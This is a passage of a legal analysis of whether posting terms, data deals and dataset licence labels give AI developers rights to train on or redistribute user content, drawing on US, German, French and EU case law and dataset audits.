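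The strongest American precedent for treating public posting as permission is *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, put stories on his website knowing that Google would store and show copies of the pages unless he added a tag telling it not to. He left the tag out, and a federal court in Nevada treated that as a licence. But Field knew who would copy his work, what they would do with it and how to stop them, whereas someone who posted a trail report in 2012 knew none of this about a training dataset. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York court refused to infer a licence from the absence of robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone.

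European courts have differed on when silence counts as consent. In 2010, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an artist had consented to thumbnails in Google's image search by putting her pictures on an open website without blocking search engines. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), a case about French rules on out-of-print books, the CJEU set a stricter test. An author can consent implicitly, but only if the author has actually been told about the future use and how to prohibit it. Nobody told Ana about Ben's dataset, so under this test her silence is not consent. The German ruling doesn't help Ben much either, because image search was already an ordinary part of the web when the artist published her pictures, but packaging posts for model training was not yet ordinary in 2012.

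### YouTube's licence to other users

YouTube's terms avoid some of these problems because uploaders license other users directly. The licence lets users reproduce, distribute and adapt videos, but "only as enabled by a feature of the Service", such as playback or embedding. A news site that embeds a YouTube video therefore doesn't have to show that the terms give it a sublicence, as Mashable and Newsweek tried to do.

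Ben's third premise is true here, because uploaders give every YouTube user a licence to their videos. But that licence doesn't cover what a dataset publisher does. It only allows use through YouTube's features, and someone who downloads thousands of videos with their own software is not using one. The licence also gives no right to use videos "independent of the Service", which publishing the files elsewhere clearly is.

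In December 2024, YouTube announced a setting that lets creators allow other companies to train models on their videos. The setting is off by default, and creators who turn it on can choose companies from a list or allow all of them. Everyone else with rights in a video, such as the owner of its music, must also agree. YouTube said at the time that its ban on unauthorised scraping still applied.

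YouTube's training setting shows a model developer whether the uploader has allowed training, which public posting alone does not. Permission to train does not include permission to distribute copies, so it would be of little use to a dataset publisher. A creator who has never opened the setting can't be treated as having agreed, since the default is no. YouTube's own licence from uploaders allows sublicensing and doesn't mention the setting, so the default reflects YouTube's policy rather than a limit in the licence.

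### Buying access from the platform

A company that signs a data deal with a platform can show an agreement meant to give it the posts, which AFP, Mashable and Newsweek could not. Reddit has made the best-known deals. Its user agreement of September 2024, which Reddit (2024) filed with the State of California, lets it make users' posts available to companies, organisations or individuals "who partner with Reddit". Twitter's terms used similar wording in the Morel case, and AFP lost partly because it did not claim to be a partner, as a paying customer could.

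Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit $60 million a year for posts to train its models. 404 Media, a technology news site, noted the report when Reddit published the filing for its stock market listing. In the filing, Reddit called users' posts "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge" and made clear that it would go on selling them to companies that train language models. It valued the data licensing deals it had signed in January 2024 at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Reddit made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, at an unpublished price.

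Reddit's user agreement did not mention AI training when Reddit signed with Google. Reddit added a sentence about training that took effect on 16 September 2024, and told California that the sentence was an example, taken from an existing policy, of what the licence already covered. If Reddit is right, the licence covered the first sales. If not, Google's permission to train on older posts depends on whether "syndication, broadcast, distribution, or publication" by partners includes training, and it was doubtful whether similar wording in Twitter's old terms did. Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, quotes the same training sentence from the agreement in force since July 2026 and complains that Reddit users cannot opt out.

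Neither contract is public, but some terms have come out indirectly. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, Reddit licenses its content to Google for search results, and to Google and OpenAI for their AI tools. In that scraping lawsuit, Reddit alleged that its agreement with Google restricts how Google may use the content and requires Google to protect it against unauthorised access. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that a policy Reddit published in May 2024 bars data licensees from using deleted posts, making content available to law enforcement agencies or using posts in ways that violate intellectual property rights.

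The restriction on intellectual property suggests that buyers don't get a guarantee covering every post. A buyer also probably couldn't publish the posts as a dataset. It would first need a contract that allowed publication, and a duty to keep unauthorised users out is strong evidence against that. Reddit also has a commercial reason to refuse, since few companies would pay for posts that Google was giving away. Even if Reddit agreed, the users' licence might not allow it. TikTok's clause allows sublicensing "through multiple tiers", while Reddit's licence is just "sublicensable". A user could argue that this lets Reddit license Google but doesn't let Google license everyone who downloads a file. Reddit could reasonably reply that the partner clause includes the word "distribution", and no court has decided the point.

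### What Reddit tells other developers

Developers without such a deal get much less. Oh and colleagues point out that these developers must accept separate terms before they can request posts through Reddit's Data API, which lets software collect data directly. The June 2023 version of those terms lets developers copy and display posts in their apps, but gives them no right to train a model on the posts without the rightsholders' express permission. It also states that users, not Reddit, own their content.

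So Reddit sells one company permission to train on a post and tells another to ask the person who wrote it. The two positions are legally compatible because Reddit can have the power to sublicense and choose not to use it for people who haven't bought a licence, just as Instagram could have that power without having used it for Newsweek. For the developer, though, being told to ask the authors is close to being refused, because a large collection of comments has a great many authors, most of them known only by a username, and some have left the site.

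The API terms also weaken any claim that posting on Reddit gives the public permission to train on posts. Reddit would have had no reason to send developers to the rightsholders if it believed that. Its user agreement gives ordinary visitors only a "personal, non-transferable" licence to use the site, and forbids them to distribute its content without a written agreement. Oh and colleagues describe large archives of Reddit posts that moved to file-sharing networks after Reddit acted against Pushshift, a service that collected posts for researchers. Most of these archives carry no licence, only a warning that copyright may protect the contents. Downloading one does not give anyone a sublicence from Reddit.

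### Ben and a paying Company C

Ben's argument fails at the third premise. Ana licensed her posts to the forum, which could have sublicensed them to Ben but never did. It gave him access to read the site and told him not to scrape it. He is in AFP's position, with the added difficulty that the terms he would rely on forbid what he did. Any defence he has will have to come from the exceptions in copyright law.

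Suppose Company C had paid the forum for the posts, under a contract that expressly allows training, instead of downloading Ben's dataset. If Ana's clause covers that use, C would have a valid sublicence and need nothing more from her under copyright. The contract would also help C in court. Under the Second Circuit's decision in *Graham v. James* (1998), once both sides accept that a licence exists and dispute only its scope, the copyright owner has to prove that the copying went beyond it.

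C would still have a problem with posts that users had no right to license. AFP took Morel's pictures from Suero's page, and Suero had no rights in them to give. If another forum user had reposted Ana's photograph from her personal website, neither that user's licence to the forum nor C's sublicence would cover it. Forums usually make users promise that they have the rights to what they post, as Reddit does. That promise may give the forum a claim against the user, but it doesn't give C permission, and under US law C can infringe copyright without knowing it.

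Deletion could be another problem. If Ana's licence lasts only as long as her post stays up, C's sublicence may end when she deletes it. American law has no clear general rule on whether a sublicence can continue after the licence it came from ends. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in *M2Trade* (2012) that a sublicence survived when the main licence ended early, but that dispute was between businesses, and the result may differ for a licence that expires on its own terms. A careful buyer would want the contract to set out what happens to deleted posts and would keep a record of which posts it received and when.

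If C then published the purchased posts as a dataset, its permission to train would not cover that. C would need a further right from the forum, which the forum could grant only if Ana's clause allowed it. Without that right, C would infringe Ana's copyright, much as Ben does, and would probably also break its contract with the forum.

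## What a dataset publisher can pass on

Ben had no permission from Ana or the forum, but he put a CC BY label on his dataset, and Company C relied on it. Under an old rule of property law, nobody can give what they don't have, and the same applies to licences. Ben can license only the rights he holds, and he holds none in Ana's photograph.

Adding more contracts to the chain doesn't create rights that the first licensee lacked. The comedy group Monty Python wrote scripts for the BBC under an agreement that allowed only minor changes without the writers' consent. The BBC licensed the programmes to Time-Life Films, with permission to edit them for commercials, and Time-Life licensed them to the American network ABC, which cut 24 minutes out of 90. In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), the Second Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction against ABC. ABC's contract permitted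 the cuts, but the BBC had probably never had the right to grant that permission.

### From the uploader to the model developer

| | Rights in Ana's photograph | What they can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | the copyright | any licence she chooses |
| The forum | a non-exclusive licence | a sublicence, within the limits of her clause |
| Ben, who scraped and published | none | rights in his own additions |
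| The site hosting Ben's dataset | none | nothing in the photograph |
| Company C | none | nothing in the photograph |

The table assumes that Ana took the photograph herself. If she had reposted someone else's, she would have had no rights to pass on, just as Lisandro Suero had none in the pictures he reposted.

Breaks of this kind are easy to miss in source code, because programmers often copy files between projects. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined copied files in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. For more than 60% of them, the dataset listed a different project of origin than a separate tracing system did. In more than a quarter of those mismatches, the licence differed too. The tracing system can also make mistakes, so the dataset was not necessarily wrong each time. Still, if a developer relies on the licence of the project where a file was found,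 that licence may come from someone who copied the file.

### What a label on a dataset covers

Ben may have some rights in his dataset. Under US law, the maker of a compilation can have copyright in an original selection or arrangement, but not in the material inside it. If Ben chose the thousand best trail reports and sorted them by difficulty, he could license that selection. If he took every page on the forum, he may have no copyright at all, because he didn't select anything. In the EU he might also claim a database right, but that wouldn't cover the posts themselves either.

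Annotations are often the most valuable thing a dataset publisher adds. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen et al., 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a dataset for testing reading comprehension. Its makers took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid people to write over 100,000 questions about them. They could license the questions, but the paragraphs belonged to Wikipedia's contributors. According to the paper, most developers nevertheless seem to assume they alone own their datasets.

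CC BY 4.0 covers only rights that the licensor "has authority to license", and it disclaims any warranty that the licensor owns the material. Company C can therefore copy Ben's sorting and notes if it credits him, but the license doesn't give it permission to use Ana's photograph or guarantee that Ben had permission.

A "research only" label has the same limit. It can restrict what people do with the publisher's own contribution, but it can't give a researcher permission to copy the posts. A university that follows the label still needs Ana's permission or a legal exception. A company that ignores the label may infringe the publisher's rights or break a contract with the publisher, in addition to any liability it has to Ana.

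Books3 is an extreme case. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. The library had no rights in the books, so the MIT licence could not grant permission to use them. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rightholders, forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

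*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a publisher can label a mixed dataset more carefully. The researchers collected 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, gave them to ten AI models and checked the web pages the models cited. The questions keep Stack Exchange's licence, the researchers' annotations are under CC BY, and the code is under the MIT licence. The researchers published only the addresses of the web pages, because they could not review the terms of every site behind 231,105 pages.

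### Copies and links

If a dataset contains only the web addresses of images, its users make the copies instead of its publisher. EU law restricts publishing a photograph itself, even one already free to view elsewhere. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a German school had posted a pupil's presentation containing a photograph from a travel website. The CJEU held that this was a new communication to the public, which required the photographer's permission. If the school had only linked to the photograph, the photographer could have ended access by taking it down.

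CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, which researchers released for training models that handle both images and text. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, describe how such a list comes about:

1. The publisher extracts image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's archive of web pages.
2. The publisher downloads the images to filter them and test models on them.
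3. The publisher releases the addresses and captions without the images.
4. Each user downloads the images again from the websites where they are stored.

The publisher of a link list may have copied every image the list links to, and needs a legal basis for that copying even if it distributes none of them. Web addresses are facts, but the list may also contain long captions or video subtitles, which can be protected expression. Publishing the list distributes copies of that text.

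Linking is safer than copying in the EU, though it carries some risk. The CJEU held in *Svensson* (2014) that linking to a work its owner has made freely available does not communicate it to a new public. Under *GS Media* (2016), linking to a work posted without permission can infringe if the linker knew or should have known this, and the Court presumes that people who link for profit knew. Ben could link to Ana's own post quite safely. Linking to an unauthorized copy of her photograph would be riskier, especially if he charged for the dataset.

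In the United States, the publisher of a link list is more likely to face a claim for secondary liability, meaning responsibility for other people's infringement. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed this liability for service providers to those who intend infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. CommonPool comes with a download tool, so its publishers clearly intended users to copy the images, but they could argue that they expected the copying to be lawful. If the copying is fair use, there is no infringement and therefore no secondary liability. If it isn't, a court would have to decide whether intending the copying was enough to make the publishers liable, which no court has yet done for a training dataset.

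Links also stop working when users delete their posts. In CommonPool's smallest version, only 9.8 million of 12.8 million images were still available when Lee and colleagues tried to download them. But people who download from the list still send requests to sites that have since objected. Many of the sites Lee and colleagues checked had blocked Common Crawl's crawler, and they suspect that these blocks came after Common Crawl had archived the pages. The usual download tool doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so blocking AI crawlers by name doesn't stop it.

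Lee and colleagues also read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in an English-language sample. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites that prohibit scraping. For many others, they couldn't check the terms, because CommonPool gives the address of the image file but not of the page it appeared on. If a blog keeps its pictures on Amazon's servers, the address leads to Amazon, and you can't tell from Amazon's terms what the blogger allowed. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the page address too, and warning the dataset's users that they will be scraping the images themselves.

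### HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M

Microsoft Research Asia published HD-VILA-100M in 2021 for research on video models. *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Snap Inc* (2026), a complaint by YouTube creators against the company behind Snapchat, says the dataset lists 3,098,462 YouTube videos, divided into about 100 million clips. The dataset contains video identifiers, start and end times and subtitle text, but no video files. According to the complaint, Snap built Panda-70M on this list and released it in 2024, with about 70.7 million clips from 3.8 million videos and new AI-written captions. The complaint doesn't explain why Panda-70M covers more videos than the original list.

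Microsoft's licence allows use "solely for Computational Use for non-commercial research". A company may fund or carry out such research, but nobody may use the data or the results in a commercial product. *Chmura v. Snap Inc* (2026), a complaint by another creator, describes this as a licence for the compilation alone. That is an allegation, but it must be right, because Microsoft didn't make the videos and YouTube's terms gave it no right to license them. Snap's rights in Panda-70M may be narrower still. US copyright protects only human authorship, so Snap may own little copyright in captions that models wrote. For the videos, Snap's download page refers users to the source dataset's licence, which is Microsoft's.

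Both complaints treat Microsoft's restrictions as an implied admission that it lacked permission for the videos. This inference is weak, since a company can forbid commercial use just to keep competitors from profiting from its work. The creators don't need the admission anyway. Golfholics, a golf channel and one of the plaintiffs, has 62 videos in each dataset. To train on one of them, a developer must download it from YouTube and needs the channel's permission or a legal exception for that copy, whatever Microsoft or Snap allows. The lawsuits concern how Snap allegedly bypassed YouTube's technical barriers when it downloaded the videos.

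### How reliable labels are

Mahari and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and legal experts, carried out the first large audit of dataset licences, covering 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Annotators looked for a licence that each dataset's creators had attached to the data itself, and compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers find datasets. The sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and the annotators reduced that share to about 30%. The sites' labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, often because someone had mistaken a code licence for a data licence.

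The error rates include missing labels. Of the 505 datasets that Hugging Face presented too permissively, 217 had no label there, though their creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. The audit also took the creators' own licences as correct without checking whether the creators owned the contents, so a label could pass the audit and still give no permission to use the posts.

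A later audit by the same group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined nearly 4,000 datasets and also recorded the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from. YouTube supplied 71% of the video data. Only 33% of video, measured in hours, had a non-commercial dataset licence, but 99% came at least partly from sources with non-commercial restrictions. The gap was wider for text, at 21% against 99.8%, largely because AI companies forbid using their models' output to build competing models. The 99% and 99.8% figures count any restriction in a source's terms, including terms that may not bind someone who never agreed to them.

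*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked changes in websites' own rules, using archived terms and robots.txt files from 14,000 web domains behind three large text collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the crawlers in the study, most of them run by AI developers. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, and among the largest sources it was 20% to 33%. A site that blocked only OpenAI counted as restricted, so the figures overstate how much text was closed to any one developer. Blocking was still common in August and September 2025, when 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

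Newer audits follow licences from datasets to models and on to finished software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked datasets labelled with one of three popular permissive licences. These licences require anyone who redistributes the material to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets lacked it. Only 27.59% of models trained on properly documented datasets preserved the dataset's copyright notice.

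In a July 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases. The problem was concentrated in a few widely used datasets, including ImageNet-1K, a collection of images that 243 models in the study used for training. Permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of cases, while each type of licence with stricter conditions did so in less than 7%.

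Jewitt and colleagues call this licence laundering, which is too strong for some cases. No court has settled whether a trained model is a derivative of its training data, and if it isn't, its developer may be free to license it on different terms. The study also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It is more convincing as evidence that a buyer can learn almost nothing about the data behind a model from its label.

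Mahari and colleagues argue that creators who attached no licence imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as available for commercial use. Jewitt and colleagues assume instead that the creators kept all their rights, which fits copyright law better because silence rarely counts as permission.

### Two removals from Hugging Face

In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a Hugging Face employee, published a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky. He had collected them through Bluesky's open data feed, along with identifiers for the accounts that wrote them. After users protested, he removed the posts and apologised for violating principles of transparency and consent. He didn't concede copyright infringement, and no court was involved. Other people soon published larger collections in response, including one of almost 300 million posts, according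 to 404 Media. Bluesky said it could not enforce its users' wishes outside its own systems.

The dispute over works from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, was about copyright. In spring 2025, a user uploaded about 12.6 million publicly accessible works from the site to Hugging Face. The Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit that runs the archive, sent a DMCA takedown notice, and Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset. The uploader contested the notice and posted the dataset on other sites. Authors who deleted or locked their stories after the scrape could not remove them from copies of the dataset that people had already downloaded.

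A fan fiction writer borrows characters and settings from someone else's book or film and can own, at most, what she adds. The archive owns even less, since its authors keep their copyright and give it only a non-exclusive licence. A takedown notice has to come from the owner of an exclusive right or the owner's agent, so a platform with only a non-exclusive licence needs its authors' authority to send one for them. Ana's forum would likewise need its users' authority to have Ben's dataset removed on copyright grounds.

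### What the host has to do

The DMCA protects a site that stores files for its users from damages for the users' copyright infringement only if the site has an agent to receive notices and a policy for excluding repeat infringers. The site must also remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it, but it has no general duty to check uploads. It loses the protection if it could control the infringement and profits directly from it.

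If Ana found her photograph in Ben's dataset, she could send the host a notice identifying the photograph and its location. The host would probably disable the file containing it, or the whole dataset, until Ben produced a version without it. Ben could send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake. The host would then normally have to restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless Ana had sued him in an American federal court by then, which would be a heavy burden for someone with one photograph in the dataset.

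This procedure doesn't fit a list of links well. If the list links to Ana's own post, the host stores no copy of her photograph and the linked page is lawful, so she may have nothing to report. The protection also covers only material the host stores for users. If van Strien published the Bluesky posts as part of his job, Hugging Face might have been responsible for them as the publisher.

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts that remove illegal content promptly after learning of it, and requires them to provide a way to report it. The 2019 copyright directive sets stricter rules for services that organise and promote users' uploads for profit, but exempts platforms for sharing open-source software. Whether a site that hosts both code and datasets qualifies for this exemption is untested.

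None of this protects Company C. The host's immunity covers storage, and taking Ben's dataset down does nothing to the copy on C's servers.

### Whether good faith helps Company C

Company C's belief that the CC BY label was valid is not a defence to infringement under US law. French civil courts also treat good faith as irrelevant to whether infringement took place.

Good faith can still reduce what C has to pay. US statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement, as they did against AFP and Getty. A court may go as low as $200 if the infringer didn't know it was infringing and had no reason to know. The label would help C argue for this reduction, but the audits make it harder to argue that relying on a label was reasonable, especially for a company whose business is training models.

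A copyright notice on the work can defeat that argument, because American courts normally give no weight to a plea of innocence if a notice appeared on published copies that the infringer could see. Extrapolating from a smaller sample, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English-language entries in CommonPool have a copyright notice or claim in the caption, the image or its metadata. A developer could run much the same search on its own data before training.

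If Ana, like most forum users, had never registered her photograph, in the United States she would have to prove her loss or C's profits from using it. Under EU law she could claim damages from C if it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. Member states may also let courts order an innocent infringer to hand over its profits or pay a preset amount. A court could still issue an injunction against further copying, even if the infringer was innocent.

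C could not easily recover the cost from Ben, whose CC BY licence disclaims any warranty about ownership. A company that buys data can insist on a warranty and on compensation if someone else turns out to own the material, though this protection depends on the seller's ability to pay.

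## When the licence clause is invalid or read narrowly in Europe

If Company C pays the forum for posts, its permission comes from the clause Ana accepted. An American court would mostly ask what that clause means. Two bodies of law also let a European court refuse to enforce the clause or give it less effect than its wording suggests. Authors' contract law restricts how authors grant rights, and it protects professionals as well as hobbyists. Consumer law lets courts strike out unfair or unclear terms that a business drafted in advance, and it mostly protects people acting outside their trade.

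### What an author grants under German law

Under German law, an author can grant rights to use her work but cannot sell the copyright itself during her lifetime. Under section 31(5) of the Copyright Act, a contract that doesn't specifically name the types of use covers only those that fit the purpose "envisaged by both parties" (Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation). The same test applies to whether the author granted a right at all and what limits it has.

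A licence to use posts "for any purpose" doesn't specify a type of use, so under section 31(5) of the German Copyright Act, a court would look for the purpose that the user and the platform shared. On a hiking forum, that is showing trail reports to other hikers, and probably also search and moderation. The company's undisclosed plan to build a chatbot would not count. Platforms can largely avoid this rule by naming AI model training in the clause, so it mainly affects old and vague clauses.

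Section 31a covers types of use that were unknown when the parties made the contract. An author can grant rights in them only in writing, which in German law normally means a signature on paper or a certified electronic one, so ticking a box is not enough. The section exempts authors who give everyone a free, non-exclusive right, as an open licence does, but this does not apply to Ana because she licensed only one company. Even after signing, the author can revoke the grant until three months after the other party has sent notice of the new use to her last known address. She cannot waive this right in advance.

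A user could argue that training a chatbot was an unknown type of use in 2012, because German courts treat a use as a separate type if it is technically and economically distinct, and hardly anyone was then paying for forum posts to build general-purpose chatbots. A platform could reply that spam filters and translation systems were already learning from text. As with foreseeability under American law, the user's argument is convincing for a chatbot but weak for a spam filter. If the user is right, a click in 2012 gave the platform no right to train a chatbot, however broad the wording.

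Section 35 requires the author's consent before the holder of an exclusive right grants further rights. It doesn't mention holders of non-exclusive rights, which platforms usually are, but they can hardly have more freedom than exclusive holders. The forum would argue that Ana consented by accepting a "sublicensable" licence. A court could apply the purpose test to that consent too, and find that it covers sublicensing to a hosting company but not to a customer building its own product.

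### What a French contract has to specify

French law sets stricter requirements for the contract itself. Under Article L131-3 of the Intellectual Property Code (Code de la propriété intellectuelle), an author transfers rights only if the contract mentions each right separately and defines the permitted exploitation by extent, purpose, place and duration. A worldwide licence "for any purpose" specifies the place but sets no real limit on purpose.

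Article L131-1 voids blanket assignments of future works. This is a difficulty for platforms because users accept the terms once and then post for years. A platform can argue that the user grants a new licence with each post, as X's wording suggests. Article L131-2 requires contracts that transfer authors' rights to be in writing, but an electronic document can meet this requirement.

Platforms can also argue that these articles concern transfers and that a non-exclusive licence transfers nothing. The Paris court that examined Twitter's terms applied the articles anyway.

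In a dispute between an advertising agency's side and its client, the Cour de cassation (1993), France's highest civil court, held that the formalities in Article L131-3 apply only to contracts made by the author, not to those that later holders make with each other. The forum's contract with Company C therefore doesn't have to list every right.

### Unfair and unclear terms

The EU's Directive 93/13 applies to terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) explains that a term is unfair under the directive if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Terms must also be in plain language. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract continues if it can work without that term.

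Courts can't review the main subject matter of a contract for fairness if the wording is plain. A platform could argue that the licence is part of that subject matter because users give it in return for a free account. That argument would be risky for a company that tells users its service is free.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has nearly the same test. It exempts terms on the main subject matter from fairness review only if they are transparent and prominent, and a licence deep in the terms of service is not prominent. Judges must consider fairness even if neither side raises it. Britain has no equivalent of the German purpose rule or the French list of required details. Ginsburg recounts that British law has traditionally not regulated authors' contracts. A British user would therefore depend on consumer law and ordinary contract interpretation.

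### The Berlin and Frankfurt rulings

The vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, challenged Facebook's terms in 2010. Bunnenberg (2012), in *Social Media Plattformen und die Rechte an Bildern*, quotes the licence, which gave Facebook a non-exclusive, transferable, sublicensable, royalty-free and worldwide right to use any protected content that members posted. An addendum for German users limited the licence to use on or in connection with Facebook.

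On 6 March 2012, the Berlin Regional Court held the clause invalid under section 307 of the Civil Code, which governs unfair standard terms. As Bunnenberg quotes the judgment, the court relied on the purpose rule, under which authors should give up as few of their rights as possible, and objected that the clause referred only to "use" without saying which acts it meant. The claimant itself complained about transparency. Ermert reports in *Berlin Court Rules Facebook Violates User Rights* that a vzbv project manager accepted that users may grant such rights.

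Less than three months later, the Federal Court of Justice undermined that reasoning in a case about publishers' standard terms for freelance journalists. It held that section 31(5) helps courts interpret a contract but can't be used to judge whether its terms are fair. According to Hoeren's critical commentary *Schade* (2012), the court also refused to judge fairness by the Copyright Act's principle of equitable remuneration. Hoeren thought the ruling left authors poorly protected, but noted that courts could still reject surprising or unclear clauses.

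The Berlin Court of Appeal nevertheless dismissed Facebook's appeal on 24 January 2014. According to vzbv's *Key Statements on the Judgment by the Court of Appeal of 01/24/2014* (2014), it had three objections:

- Facebook could sell sublicences to other companies without giving users a share.
- The clause did not define the purpose of the licence.
- Almost anything could count as a "connection" with Facebook.

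The first objection fits a data deal fairly well, but it is the least secure of the three because it relies on the remuneration principle, which the Federal Court had rejected as a standard. The other two don't have this weakness because they concern clarity, but a platform could meet them by stating its purposes precisely.

The Federal Court broadly confirmed the Berlin judgment in January 2016, according to vzbv's *Landmark judgment of the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH)* (2016). The announcement is mainly about Facebook's invitation emails, so it adds little authority on the licence. In February the Regional Court fined Facebook €100,000 for not amending the clause as ordered. Facebook said it had since updated its terms and would pay the fine (Associated Press, *German court fines Facebook over site's terms of service*, 2016).

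In cases like this, where an association challenges a clause in the abstract, German courts judge whether the clause is lawful on the reading that is worst for customers. In a dispute over one contract, they resolve doubts against the party that drafted it, as OLG München's *Auslegung einer nachträglichen "Buyout"-Klausel* (2022) confirms for a copyright buy-out. A vague clause is therefore likely to be held invalid in an association's challenge and read narrowly in a contract dispute.

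The Oberlandesgericht Frankfurt am Main (2024), a higher regional court, was more lenient about a newspaper's terms. They let the *Frankfurter Rundschau* publish and distribute contributions that readers posted on its website, or have others do so, without limits of time or place. A consumer association called this unreasonable, but the court dismissed its claim. The paper had good reason to want such a licence because websites are available worldwide and newspapers keep archives. Readers also kept their statutory right to recall a work that no longer reflected their convictions, because the clause didn't exclude it.

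The court doubted whether it could review a copyright grant for fairness, but left the question open for contracts in which the grant is a side issue. It used section 31(5) to interpret the clause. On that approach, the newspaper has a valid licence to publish comments but probably no right to train a model on them, since the clause doesn't mention training. Someone whom the newspaper authorised to publish the comments as a dataset would have a better argument than a developer who trains a model on them, because the clause mentions publication by others.

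### The Paris rulings

On 7 August 2018, the Paris court of first instance ordered the removal of more than 250 of Twitter's terms, according to BEUC's *UFC-Que Choisir gets hundreds of terms removed from Twitter's policy* (2018). *Paris tribunal guts Twitter's T&Cs* (2018) explains that the copyright licence was among them. The lawsuit, brought by the French consumer association UFC-Que Choisir, lasted more than four years and covered four versions of the terms because Twitter changed them so often.

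Twitter's terms told users "What's yours is yours" and then took a worldwide, free licence to use, copy and distribute their posts. DWW's *French court strikes down copyright licensing provisions* calls this a contradiction. The French court objected under the Intellectual Property Code that the clause did not specify the works, rights and uses precisely enough. It also treated users as consumers even though they paid no money. Twitter had to change its documents for French users and publish the judgment, according to Soulier Avocats' *Clauses abusives et données à caractère personnel*.

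The association won two similar cases in 2019. On 12 February, the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2019) ruled on the terms of Google+, Google's former social network, in an action that relied on the Intellectual Property Code and on consumer and data protection law. It ruled against Facebook in April. These are first-instance rulings on wording that the companies have since replaced, so they don't bind a court examining today's terms, but they show that a Paris court will apply the French formalities to a social network's standard licence.

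### Clauses that name AI training

Newer clauses that explicitly mention training avoid part of the Berlin and Paris objections, because users can no longer complain that the use was hidden, at least if the clause is easy to find. The imbalance remains, since the licence may be permanent and allow sublicensing, and users often can't refuse it without losing their account. French law would also still require limits on purpose and duration.

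Pandit and colleagues examined the terms of six AI services as of November 2025. Five of the six stated that the provider trains on users' inputs and the service's outputs unless the user opts out. All but DeepSeek's forbade users to train models on the outputs. The researchers consider such terms potentially unfair, but this is their assessment, not a court's. They also concede that training might be a fair exchange for a free service, a point that a forum would probably cite.

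In May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. It decided the case under data protection and platform competition rules, so the ruling is not authority on whether a copyright licence is valid.

### Creators who are not consumers

The Directive does not protect people acting for business purposes, and many of the most valuable posts come from people who earn money from them. Someone who runs a golf channel funded by advertising, for example, would have difficulty qualifying as a consumer of YouTube.

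It is not always clear whether a user is a consumer. In *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), the CJEU held that a man who used Facebook privately did not lose consumer status by publishing books, giving lectures and running a website about his dispute with the company. It added that a user can lose that status if his use of the service later becomes mainly professional. The UK Act similarly protects people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade.

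Professionals in Germany can still rely on section 307, which also covers contracts between businesses. In *Missbrauch des Verteilungsplans* (2012), the BGH applied it to the standard contract of GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers. A challenge can still fail, as in *Microstock-Portal* (2023), where the BGH upheld a term in which photographers on a stock image site gave up their right to a credit. French professionals keep the protection of Article L131-3 because it depends on being an author.

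### Which country's law applies

Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a platform's terms can choose Californian or Irish law, for example, but a consumer keeps the mandatory protection of the country where she lives if the business directs its activities there. A French-language version of the site or advertising aimed at French users would help to show that a business directs its activities to France, but it is not enough that people there can open the site.

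The table assumes that the forum does target France.

| Question | Ana posts as a hobby | Ana posts for her business |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clause valid, and what does it mean? | the law named in the terms, plus mandatory French protection | mainly the law named in the terms |
| Did the copying infringe copyright? | the law of each country for which she claims protection | the same |

Rome I protects consumers through any rule that parties can't contract out of. These rules plainly include the law on unfair terms and arguably include Article L131-3, though that article protects authors and not consumers as such. The German purpose rule is less likely to apply to a contract under foreign law. In *Hi Hotel II* (2014), which concerned a photographer, the Federal Court of Justice held that section 31(5) does not override the foreign law that governs a contract. The Copyright Act's list of rules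 that apply despite a choice of foreign law covers equitable remuneration but not section 31.

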